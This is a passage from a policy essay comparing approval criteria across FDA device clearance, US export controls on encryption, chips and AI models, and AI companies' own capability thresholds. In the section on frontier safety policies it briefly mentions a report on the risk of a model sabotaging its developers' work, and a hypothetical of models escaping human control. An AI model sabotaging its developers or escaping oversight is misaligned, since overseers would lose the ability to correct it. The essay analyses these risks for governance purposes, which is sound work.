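| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled by the end of 2019 | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Subject to the most serious kind of recall | 0.8% | 5.2% |

After allowing for time on the market, devices with premarket approval were 2.7 times as likely to face a recall at any given time as devices cleared by comparison with earlier ones, and 7.3 times as likely to face a recall of the most serious kind. This doesn't show that comparison is safer, because premarket approval is for the riskiest devices, and their manufacturers more often have to keep studying them after they go on sale, which reveals more faults. Nobody has run a fair test, which would send similar devices through both routes.

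Most cleared devices are never recalled. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) covers 48,376 devices that the FDA cleared from 2008 to 2023. Manufacturers had recalled 6.2% of the plastic surgery devices and 11.4% of the rest. But recalls are an imperfect measure of harm. Some recalls concern only packaging, and a manufacturer may stop selling a harmful device without recalling it, which is how most of the 2012 mesh orders ended.

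Stronger evidence against lenient predicates comes from *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), a study in the medical journal JAMA. The researchers examined 156 cleared devices that had the most serious type of recall between 2017 and 2021. They could identify predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44%) had used a predicate with a recall of the same severity. They also examined 265 later devices that had used the recalled ones as predicates. Devices with seriously recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a serious recall themselves (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

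A ratio that large is hard to dismiss, but the recalled predicate may not have caused the later recall. Some types of device are inherently dangerous, and some manufacturers repeatedly update their own faulty products. Matching reduces these differences but doesn't remove all of them. A manufacturer may even cite a recalled device because the new device fixes the old one's flaw. Even without knowing the cause, a reviewer could reasonably demand more evidence from anyone who cites a recalled predicate.

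In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an independent body of experts, recommended phasing the system out, but the FDA kept it. The institute's committee reasoned that comparing a new device with an untested one can't establish that the new one is safe, though it did not claim that unsafe devices were causing a public-health crisis.

Its defenders mainly value speed. The FDA clears about 2,800 devices a year by comparing them with earlier devices and gives premarket approval to about 31, so requiring a trial for every cleared device would be an enormous change. A small improvement to a pump or a scanner might never reach patients if it needed a trial. Pinar Karaca-Mandic, who worked on a second JAMA study of recalls and wanted more guidance on risky predicates, still said that the process "energizes innovation and competition", according to Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics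 are associated with recalls* (2023). Her argument is much stronger for a pump that a nurse can replace than for an implant that a surgeon must remove.

Premarket approval has limits too. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes research on 193 devices with premarket approval, in which most features of the device and its main trial did not predict later recalls. But the research covered only approved devices, so it can't show how many bad ones the trials kept off the market.

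### Attempts to improve the choice of predicates

In November 2018 the FDA announced that it wanted manufacturers to use more modern predicates. It considered publishing the names of newly cleared devices that relied on old ones, starting with predicates more than ten years old. After reading public comments, the agency dropped its focus on age. An old implant may have decades of evidence behind it, whereas a recent predicate suits software better because it is more likely to have current security features. The second JAMA study later supported the FDA's decision, finding that devices with older predicates were less likely to be recalled. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81% more likely than average to be recalled, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported.

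In September 2023 the FDA proposed four "best practices" instead. A manufacturer should prefer a predicate that the agency cleared using well-established test methods, that has performed as expected since, that has no unresolved safety problem in its design or use, and that has had no recall for a design flaw. If no such predicate exists, the manufacturer should explain how the new device avoids the old one's faults. It should also summarise its choice in the public record of the clearance. If DePuy had followed this advice, it would have had to examine the recent performance of the hips it cited, but not that of the abandoned hips several generations back.

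The 2023 proposal made little progress. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, a plan from the FDA's device centre, put it on an "Under Construction" list, along with proposals on clinical data and on evidence for implants. That list is for documents the agency intends to develop when resources permit but has not made a priority. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's main priorities for fiscal 2027, published on October 1, 2026, were guidance on AI-enabled devices and surgical robots. Even if the FDA finalised the 2023 proposal, it would only be advice. A manufacturer could still cite as a predicate a device that its maker had voluntarily recalled, and the FDA could not reject the predicate for that reason alone.

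## What does export review show about secret and negotiable criteria?

The US government keeps most export licences confidential, and sometimes the reasons for them as well. An American exporter therefore usually can't look up an earlier licence and cite it, whereas the maker of a new medical device can choose from thousands of earlier clearances. This secrecy has allowed officials and companies to settle in private what may be exported and on what terms.

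### How officials decide on a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, reviews exports of most products that have both civilian and military uses. Whether a company needs a licence depends on the product, its destination, the customer and the intended use. If it needs one, officials start from a published policy for that kind of application. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason not to. A presumption of approval works the other way round, and case-by-case review starts with no presumption. These policies give an applicant some idea of its chances, but they do not define a passing result.

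BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence for something it could export freely the day before. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. It doesn't publish them, though it often follows them with a public rule. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that a letter takes effect at once, without the public comment period that normally comes before a regulation. The immediate effect is useful when a shipment is about to leave, but a competitor with a similar product may never learn where the government set the limit.

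### What was new about the letter to Anthropic

An "is informed" letter took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions the letter relied on. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, is the source of the letter's language about foreign military intelligence.

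The government had not treated an AI model as a controlled product before. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration abandoned, would have controlled model weights, the numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy of a model. But Fable 5's customers never received its weights. They sent it questions and got answers over the internet. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export, and Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked that power.

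The letter's reach was also new. Section 744.22 concerns a list of countries, but the letter required a licence for every foreign person worldwide. The department could argue that a spy can open an account from anywhere. It could also point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the second argument would probably fail, because showing a foreigner in the United States a program's human-readable source code can count as an export, but giving them the machine-readable version does not, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

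Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible but calls the letter "standardless". He also relays the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who says officials first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and sent the letter only after the company refused. Anthropic considered the flaw minor. If Sacks is right, the letter was part of a negotiation that had already begun.

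An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the last restrictions a week later. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use the same law in a more orderly way. Once BIS has identified the technical features that concern it, the agency could publish them in a holding category for newly controlled products, where every developer could read them.

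### Encryption as a weapon

The government has dealt with this before with encryption software, which scrambles a message so only someone with the right key can read it. For decades the State Department kept encryption on the Munitions List, along with weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, judged whether an export would harm national security. By the early 1990s companies badly wanted to move their products to the Commerce Control List, which covers goods with civilian uses. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by a committee of outside experts, compares the two lists.

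| | Munitions List | Commerce Control List |
|---|---|---|
| What puts a product on the list | It falls into a broad category | It exceeds stated performance figures |
| Grounds for refusing a licence | Very general, such as the national interest | Specific, such as likely diversion to a banned country |
| Time limit for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Whether foreigners sell the same thing | Officials may ignore it | Officials must consider it |
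| Review by a judge | No | Yes |

On July 17, 1992, the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association, an industry group, that mass-market programs would qualify for the Commerce list if they used either of two approved encryption methods with a 40-bit key, meaning a string of 40 ones and zeros. Until then, officials had licensed some products with encryption individually, but no company could count on a licence. Reason's *Code Words* (1992) overstated the restriction when it reported that the NSA had effectively prohibited such exports.

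The State Department's test gave software companies a real pass-fail criterion. The department sent a company test data and a key, and the company sent back the encrypted result. If the result matched the known answer, the program qualified automatically. Officials published the detailed conditions in a State Department newsletter, not in the Federal Register, so they could change them without asking for public comment.

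The National Research Council's committee found no specific analytical basis for choosing 40 bits and thought the figure most likely came from political compromises among everyone involved. Garfinkel reported at the time, in *NSA allows encryption*, that critics warned such short keys would "promulgate a false sense of security".

### How 40 bits stopped being enough

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and an eavesdropper with a fast enough computer can try them all. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers to search for the key to a test order sent to Netscape's online shop. He recovered the order in eight days. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also needed eight days, but used a single graphics computer that cost $83,000. It tried 830,000 keys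 a second and would have taken 15 days to try them all.

Every extra bit doubles the work of breaking a key. At the student's speed, a 56-bit key could have taken about 2,750 years. But computers kept improving. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every 18 months, a key must grow by one bit in that time to remain equally expensive to break. A fixed limit of 40 bits therefore permitted less protection each year. The limit lost its value even though the results met it exactly, unlike in the O-ring case, where engineers kept the written standard but accepted worse results.

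The NSA did not necessarily see this as a failure. It wanted exported encryption to be weak enough to break, so a product passed the review by being less secure. But the limit also weakened encryption inside the United States, where the law allowed keys of any length, because many companies didn't want to make and support two versions of a product. Netscape's downloadable browser had only exportable encryption, and Americans used it much more widely than the stronger version sold in shops. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with 40-bit encryption, which American customers could replace but often wouldn't.

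Companies could bargain for exceptions. In January 1996 Lotus won approval to export software with 64-bit keys by agreeing to reveal 24 bits of each key to the US government, according to Washington Technology's *Lotus Breaks Cryptography Coalition* (1996). A foreign spy would need about 17 million times as much computing power to break a 64-bit key as a 40-bit one, while the US government still had only 40 bits to find. The deal protected customers from most eavesdroppers and preserved what the NSA had gained in 1992, but other companies could not have learned from any regulation that it was available.

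### Unwritten exemptions and uncounted refusals

Officials also granted exemptions that they had never written into the regulations. The National Research Council found that they generally let banks and American-controlled companies use stronger encryption abroad but had not specified how strong it could be. A seller often could not find out in advance whether a foreign customer counted as American-controlled. Officials assured one company that its application to use its own software with its foreign offices would get "rubber-stamp" approval, but the company was still waiting more than a year later.

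Officials did not always explain why they refused a licence. Some of the reasons were classified, and no independent body heard appeals. A company that was refused might therefore not know whether to lengthen the key, change the customer or abandon the product. Virtually every industry representative who spoke to the committee complained about this unpredictability. Large companies could at least hire experienced staff, but small ones were the most likely to leave encryption out of their products.

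Security officials told the committee that they approved nearly all applications, usually within a few weeks. Companies replied that the real review happened earlier, in informal talks with the NSA, and that they did not apply if the agency told them they would fail. If 100 companies wanted to export a product, and officials privately discouraged 40 from applying and approved 57 of the other 60, the approval rate would be 95%, but only 57% of the companies would get what they wanted. Counting approvals of "trusted partners" in the AI review of 2026 would have the same problem, because developers may never propose a customer they expect officials to reject.

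Officials also could not assume that exporters who stayed silent were satisfied. Several companies would speak to the committee only in confidence, because they feared that public criticism might hurt their next application. A very small number said they were fairly comfortable with the system. The committee had not surveyed all exporters, so it could not tell how common either view was.

Officials worried about precedent, even though applicants could seldom read earlier decisions. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* contained printed encryption programs and came with a disk of the same programs. The State Department allowed exports of the book but not the disk. Cryptographers found this ridiculous ("They think that terrorists can't type?"). The committee saw some logic in it, because typing in the programs takes effort and introduces mistakes, and approving the disk would have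 made it very hard to refuse similar software later.

### *Bernstein* and the end of most encryption controls

In late 1996 President Clinton moved export control of civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Approval also came to depend partly on what a company agreed to build, because new rules let companies export 56-bit products for a time if they promised to develop key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key.

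After the move, the government withheld from encryption companies important protections that normally came with the Commerce list. Fletcher (1999) explains in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* that the usual exception for software already available abroad did not apply to encryption, and that no judge could review a final refusal. Officials decided each case based on whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline.

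As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it, the program's source code, and instructions in English. The State Department told him that he needed a licence for all three. A long exchange of letters failed to establish what the rules covered, and he sued. The department only then conceded that he could publish the paper.

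In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as economists use graphs, so the licensing rules restrained speech before publication. The Constitution allows such a restraint only if it lasts for a short, fixed time, a judge reviews it quickly, and the censor must go to court and carry the burden of proof. The encryption rules met none of these conditions and let officials hold back speech indefinitely, she wrote, "with no clear criteria for review".

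Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He saw source code as mainly a tool for making a computer do something, and thought few people exported it to discuss ideas. He thought Bernstein could still have argued that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work. The majority limited its ruling to expression, so it would have done little for a company selling finished encryption products. Later in 1999 the court withdrew the majority opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before that happened. The opinion is an important criticism of licensing without criteria, but because it was withdrawn, it is not a binding precedent.

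By then the administration had already begun to loosen the controls. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, it relaxed the rules for 56-bit encryption in 1998 and retreated from its demands for key recovery. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to most customers after a technical review, and the rules took effect in January 2000. The ruling for Bernstein may have hastened these changes, but software companies had been lobbying for years, and more foreign products were becoming available.

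The National Research Council's committee concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption, because few foreign companies sold general-purpose software with good encryption built in. The NSA probably gained several years of access to messages it would otherwise have been unable to read. The cost in sales is uncertain. The committee could not estimate the affected market to within a factor of 100, although it thought a few hundred million dollars a year was a plausible minimum.

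Some of the harm from the export limits came much later. Many web servers had included a weak mode that met the old limits so that they could communicate with exported software. The 1992 conditions, for instance, capped one kind of key, used to set up a secure connection, at 512 bits. (Keys of this kind have to be much longer than ordinary ones to be equally secure.) After 2000 hardly anyone needed the weak mode, but many servers still supported it. In 2015 researchers disclosed two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that could let an attacker who intercepted a connection trick up-to-date software into using export-strength keys, which researchers could by then break with rented or university computers. The limit was still putting people at risk fifteen years after the government dropped it, including Americans, whose encryption it was never meant to restrict.

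### Investment review and the right to answer

The review of foreign purchases of American companies uses an even vaguer test. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, examines whether a purchase threatens national security, and the President can block it. Congress listed factors to consider but deliberately left "national security" undefined so that presidents could respond to unforeseen threats. The committee can let a purchase go ahead on conditions, which it often negotiates with the buyer.

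In March 2012 Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four small companies planning to build wind farms in Oregon, near airspace that the Navy used for training. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014), CFIUS found a threat to national security and ordered a halt to construction. The President then required Ralls to sell. The government did not show Ralls the evidence behind its decision.

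The appeals court held that this was unconstitutional. Ralls owned the wind-farm companies, and before taking them away the government had to tell Ralls what it planned to do, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The law firm Morgan Lewis stresses that the ruling was narrow. The government can still withhold classified information, and possibly unclassified material covered by executive privilege. Ralls also couldn't ask a court to overrule the President's judgment that the purchase was a threat.

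Ralls therefore won a better procedure but no criterion, and it still could not have learned how far a wind farm must be from a naval training area. But a company that can see the evidence can correct mistakes in it or offer a change, such as moving a turbine. A right like the one Ralls won would probably have entitled Anthropic to see the unclassified evidence against Fable 5 in writing before it had to switch off its models. It is less certain that courts would extend that right to exports, because Ralls had lost property it already owned, while an exporter is asking for permission.

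### Licences for Nvidia's chips

BIS has set much more precise limits for AI chips than for AI models, and Nvidia has twice designed products to fall just within them. In October 2022 the bureau restricted sales to China of chips that combined high computing power with very fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions that had slower connections. BIS tightened the limits in 2023, and Nvidia produced the H20, which complied with the new limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 as well.

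In August 2025 the government began to grant those licences, after Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales to China. On December 8 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Loveless's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* reports that the government's share of those sales would be 25%.

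The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, turned the announcement into a rule. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two performance limits, one for processing power and one for the speed at which the chip reads its memory. An applicant must also meet several conditions:

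- Exports to China must not delay any American customer's order, and must total no more than half of what the company has sold in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list remote users connected with China, Russia and certain other countries.
- An independent American laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as the application describes.

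A company can check most of the conditions before it applies, but the performance limits determine only how officials will review the application. Officials may still refuse a company that meets every condition, and the rule does not specify the grounds for refusal.

The rule does not list the 25% payment as a condition, but it made the payment easier to collect. The rule covers only chips shipped from the United States. The same chips shipped to China from another country still face a presumption of denial, according to the law firm Covington (2026). Nvidia's chips come mainly from Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States first, and in the same week the President imposed a 25% tariff on such imports. Sending the chips through an American laboratory also has a security purpose. Collecting the money as an import tariff avoids the Constitution's ban on taxing exports and the export-control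 law's ban on charging a fee for a licence application.

The payments are good evidence that the terms of approval had become negotiable, because an H20 is as useful to a Chinese military laboratory after Nvidia has paid 15% as before. In this respect the deal was worse than Lotus's 1996 deal, in which the company gave the government a concession that directly addressed its objection.

The decision to allow the sales is harder to judge. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the H200 rule in an agency press release, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Officials may sincerely have concluded that it is safer for Chinese companies to depend on American chips than to develop their own. If so, they changed the policy for a reason they could defend without the money. But outsiders can't tell how much the money mattered,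 and a government that earns a share of every sale has a reason to approve more of them. That incentive could weaken the review in much the same way as regulatory capture, though it differs from the usual kind because the government was taking money from the industry.

### The case for keeping criteria secret

Nvidia's chips are also the best argument for keeping criteria secret. Each time BIS published a limit, Nvidia designed a product that met it but kept much of what made the original valuable. The National Research Council's committee had observed in 1996 that when a rule is clear, companies tend to go "right up to the line" and look for ways around it.

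A published limit can reveal what a government is able to do. In the 1990s many people assumed that the NSA could easily break any encryption it allowed companies to export. If they were right, foreign governments could work out from the 40-bit limit which codes to avoid.

The danger was also real. Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997) quotes Ed Appel, a White House counterintelligence official, warning that with unbreakable encryption everywhere it would become "impossible for law enforcement to function". He was too pessimistic, since police still solve crimes now that strong encryption is standard on phones, but officials in 1997 could not know that. Discretion lets officials act when they are unsure how serious a threat is and cannot yet define it.

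These arguments justify hiding some things better than others. Foreign governments could learn much more from the exact score at which an AI model counts as dangerous than from the name of the agency that decides, the deadline, or a company's right to reply to unclassified evidence. Officials could also tell a refused company the reasons in confidence, as they could have done with many of the encryption exporters. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States lacks both a standard process for judging the security risks of AI models and proportionate remedies when it finds a problem, so it falls back on emergency export controls and private pressure. The government could establish both the process and the remedies without publishing classified numbers.

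## Do AI companies' own capability thresholds fill the gap?

The US government has not said publicly what result would stop the release of an AI model, but several AI companies have published their own capability thresholds. Anthropic was first, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. Their policies are fairly specific about when a company must take more precautions, but much vaguer about which precautions are enough.

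### How a threshold leads to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. Staff test a model and report whether it has crossed either one. If it reaches High, they also report on how well the company's safeguards work. An internal committee reads both reports, estimates the remaining risk, and advises the company's leaders on whether the model is "safe enough to deploy", as OpenAI put it in 2025. The leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

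In September 2026 OpenAI placed a model, Astra, in the Critical category for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards for the release. Crossing even the highest threshold therefore adds a condition for release rather than ruling it out. The framework's condition is that risks be "sufficiently minimized", and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

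Companies don't always wait for proof that a model has crossed a threshold. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported that by December 2025 the company was planning as though its new models could reach the High threshold. This is a sensible precaution when tests are uncertain, but it makes the threshold less important, because release then depends almost entirely on whether the safeguards are good enough.

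### One threshold at three companies

All three companies have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because new abilities could then appear faster than anyone can test them.

| Company and date of wording | Threshold | What can be measured | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | AI doubles the rate of progress, fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Scores of successive models over time | Which scores represent overall progress, and how much of the speed-up is due to AI |
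| OpenAI, April 2025 (Critical) | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Time between models | What counts as "superhuman" or as a new generation |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Scores of successive models over time | What "substantially" means, and which past period to compare |

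OpenAI's threshold has the most exact number, but the company decides which of its models count as a new generation. Anthropic's number is almost as exact, but nobody can confirm a doubled yearly rate until the year is nearly over. By then the company would have made about two years' worth of progress at the ordinary rate, using the model whose effects it was trying to measure.

Small differences in wording can change whether a threshold is met. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that readers could have taken its threshold to mean either that AI had doubled the rate of progress or that AI had doubled researchers' productivity. The two can differ widely because progress also depends on computing power. If research work and computing power mattered equally, doubling researchers' productivity alone would make progress only about 40% faster (√2 ≈ 1.41). Anthropic said it meant the rate of progress,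 which is harder to double.

Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", but its own staff make them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, welcomes a new tier of capability levels and a stronger security standard. But it finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment and has limited accountability to outsiders.

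### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic has revised its policy more often than either rival and keeps a public log of the changes, so outsiders can check whether its criteria have drifted. The 2023 version sorted models into AI Safety Levels. It defined the safeguards for ASL-3, the first level that no existing model had reached, and Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This was a reasonable way to begin without complete criteria, because the deadline depended on the models' abilities and would come sooner if they improved faster than expected.

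A year later Anthropic reported several small failures to follow its own policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The policy also required a safety margin, so that a model would stay below the threshold even after a sixfold increase in scale, but tests in one area had not been designed to show this. Anthropic judged that these failures had created no more than minimal risk. It then extended the time between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work, and noted that its methods could not predict the safety margin with confidence.

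Each explanation is plausible, but so were NASA engineers' explanations for O-ring erosion. The company had missed a requirement and then relaxed it. Unlike NASA, it published both the failure and the change, so critics could object before anything went wrong.

In March 2025 Anthropic defined higher thresholds, including one for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It did not yet specify the full ASL-4 safeguards that such a model would need. Two months later it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Whether Anthropic had kept its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 depends on whether the definition had to include those safeguards. Later versions of the policy dropped the promise.

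Anthropic switched on its stricter ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold for weapons, though it had not established that it had. In one of the company's trials, people using Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high on plans for acquiring a biological weapon as people with only the internet. No one could say exactly what that ratio meant for a real attack. Anthropic took on the burden of proof by treating the unclear result as a reason for more protection.

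But eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed what ASL-3 security had to protect against. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and now it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, objected that the company had weakened its security requirement just before having to meet it. Of all the revisions, this one looks most like a change made to suit the company. Still, stopping a skilled employee from stealing a model is very hard, and a narrower standard that Anthropic meets may be more useful than a broad one it fails.

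By February 2026 Anthropic was struggling to apply another threshold, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its developers' work, although its policy required such a report only for models above the threshold. This was a good response because it produced evidence without first settling whether the model had crossed a threshold that had become hard to measure.

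Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped its unconditional promise to pause. The new version separates what the company thinks the whole industry should do from what it will do alone. It also requires regular risk reports on Anthropic's models, and outsiders review some of these reports. Anthropic presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made little sense for a company to promise to stop on its own if competitors kept going. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, told TIME he was worried that without fixed thresholds danger could rise gradually, without any single moment setting off an alarm.

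The company openly decided on the 2026 rewrite and gave reasons for it, so it wasn't drift. The smaller changes of 2024 and 2025 look more like drift, since each seemed minor and several loosened a requirement. But in April 2026 the company strengthened oversight by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its public mission, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

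### When a rival is less careful

In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to relax its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless development of AI. From 2024 it could also consider lower safeguards if any other developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection. The 2026 rewrite added an appendix on competitors, which is still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). According to TIME, the company now promises to delay development if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Under those conditions, a company in second place could continue development even if it considered the risk significant.

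OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the rival.

A decent argument for such clauses is that if criminals can already use an unguarded model, strict filters on an equally capable one may inconvenience honest users without stopping any crime. But a company can rarely inspect a rival's safeguards, and it has a commercial reason to think badly of them. If every developer only has to do a little better than the least careful one, that developer sets the standard for all, much as the most lenient past approval can set the standard for later applicants.

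Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this helps little if even the best company's practices are inadequate, and that Anthropic speeds up the race by trying to lead it. There is some evidence for both views. Other companies adopted policies like Anthropic's, but Anthropic later gave up the promise that would have burdened it most, and competition was one of its reasons.

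### Judging a model only by the risk it adds

A developer can also argue that its new model is acceptable because it adds little to the danger from models already on the market. Anthropic made this argument about Fable 5 in June 2026, when it showed that weaker models could reproduce the results of the Amazon bypass.

The released model then becomes the baseline for later models, like a predicate in device clearance, and nobody has to show that it was safe. Suppose a beginner has a 1% chance of completing some attack without AI, and developers may release any model that raises the chance by no more than a fifth over the best model available. After ten releases, each at the limit, the chance would be about 6.2% (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). If reviewers instead compared every model with the original 1% and set the limit at 2%, they would refuse the fourth release.

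OpenAI partly avoids this problem. Its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a beginner using the model with a beginner using tools that existed in 2021. But this baseline becomes less realistic every year. A company might hold back a model that is dangerous by 2021 standards but gives criminals nothing they can't already get elsewhere.

Added risk is a better measure for some dangers than for others. A criminal needs only one helpful model, so a second, similar one may make little difference. But the risk of losing control of a model grows with each company that runs one, because each could have its own accident. If ten companies each ran a model with an independent 1% chance per year of escaping human control, the chance of at least one escape in a year would be almost 10%, though each company could correctly say that it had added only about one percentage point.

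### What companies promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies were to publish these acceptance thresholds by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

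METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted 12 developers with published safety policies, so roughly eight of the 20 signatories had not published one that METR recognised. Those that did publish mostly described dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require, which is easier than defining how much risk is intolerable. In a progress report before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) pointed to the framework it had first published in December 2023, five months before it made the commitments. The commitments were voluntary, so companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty.

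### California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A company may rewrite its framework, but must publish any significant change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

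*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach. Companies have much of the expertise, and officials still know too little about AI risks to write good rules. The law therefore lets companies design their own precautions and gives the state ways to check them. The evidence this produces can inform stricter laws later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

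The law makes companies' promises enforceable but doesn't specify what they must promise. A developer that wrote "no more than 5% of dangerous requests" would risk a penalty at 6%, but it would be much harder to show that a developer had broken a promise of "adequate safeguards". The law may therefore discourage the precise criteria that would make it most useful, unless officials insist on detail. The Carnegie report lists the frameworks' level of detail among the choices California still has to make.

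An early dispute showed how much a framework's wording matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the new law. OpenAI had treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity. The group believed that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, which OpenAI had not applied. OpenAI told Fortune that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. That may well have been its intention, but OpenAI had more at stake in how the wording was interpreted than an outsider who had written the framework would have had.

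In May OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to address California's law and the EU's code of practice. It overlaps with the company's Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including for practices that go beyond the law. It is unclear whether California could enforce a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

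### OpenAI's pauses and new reviews

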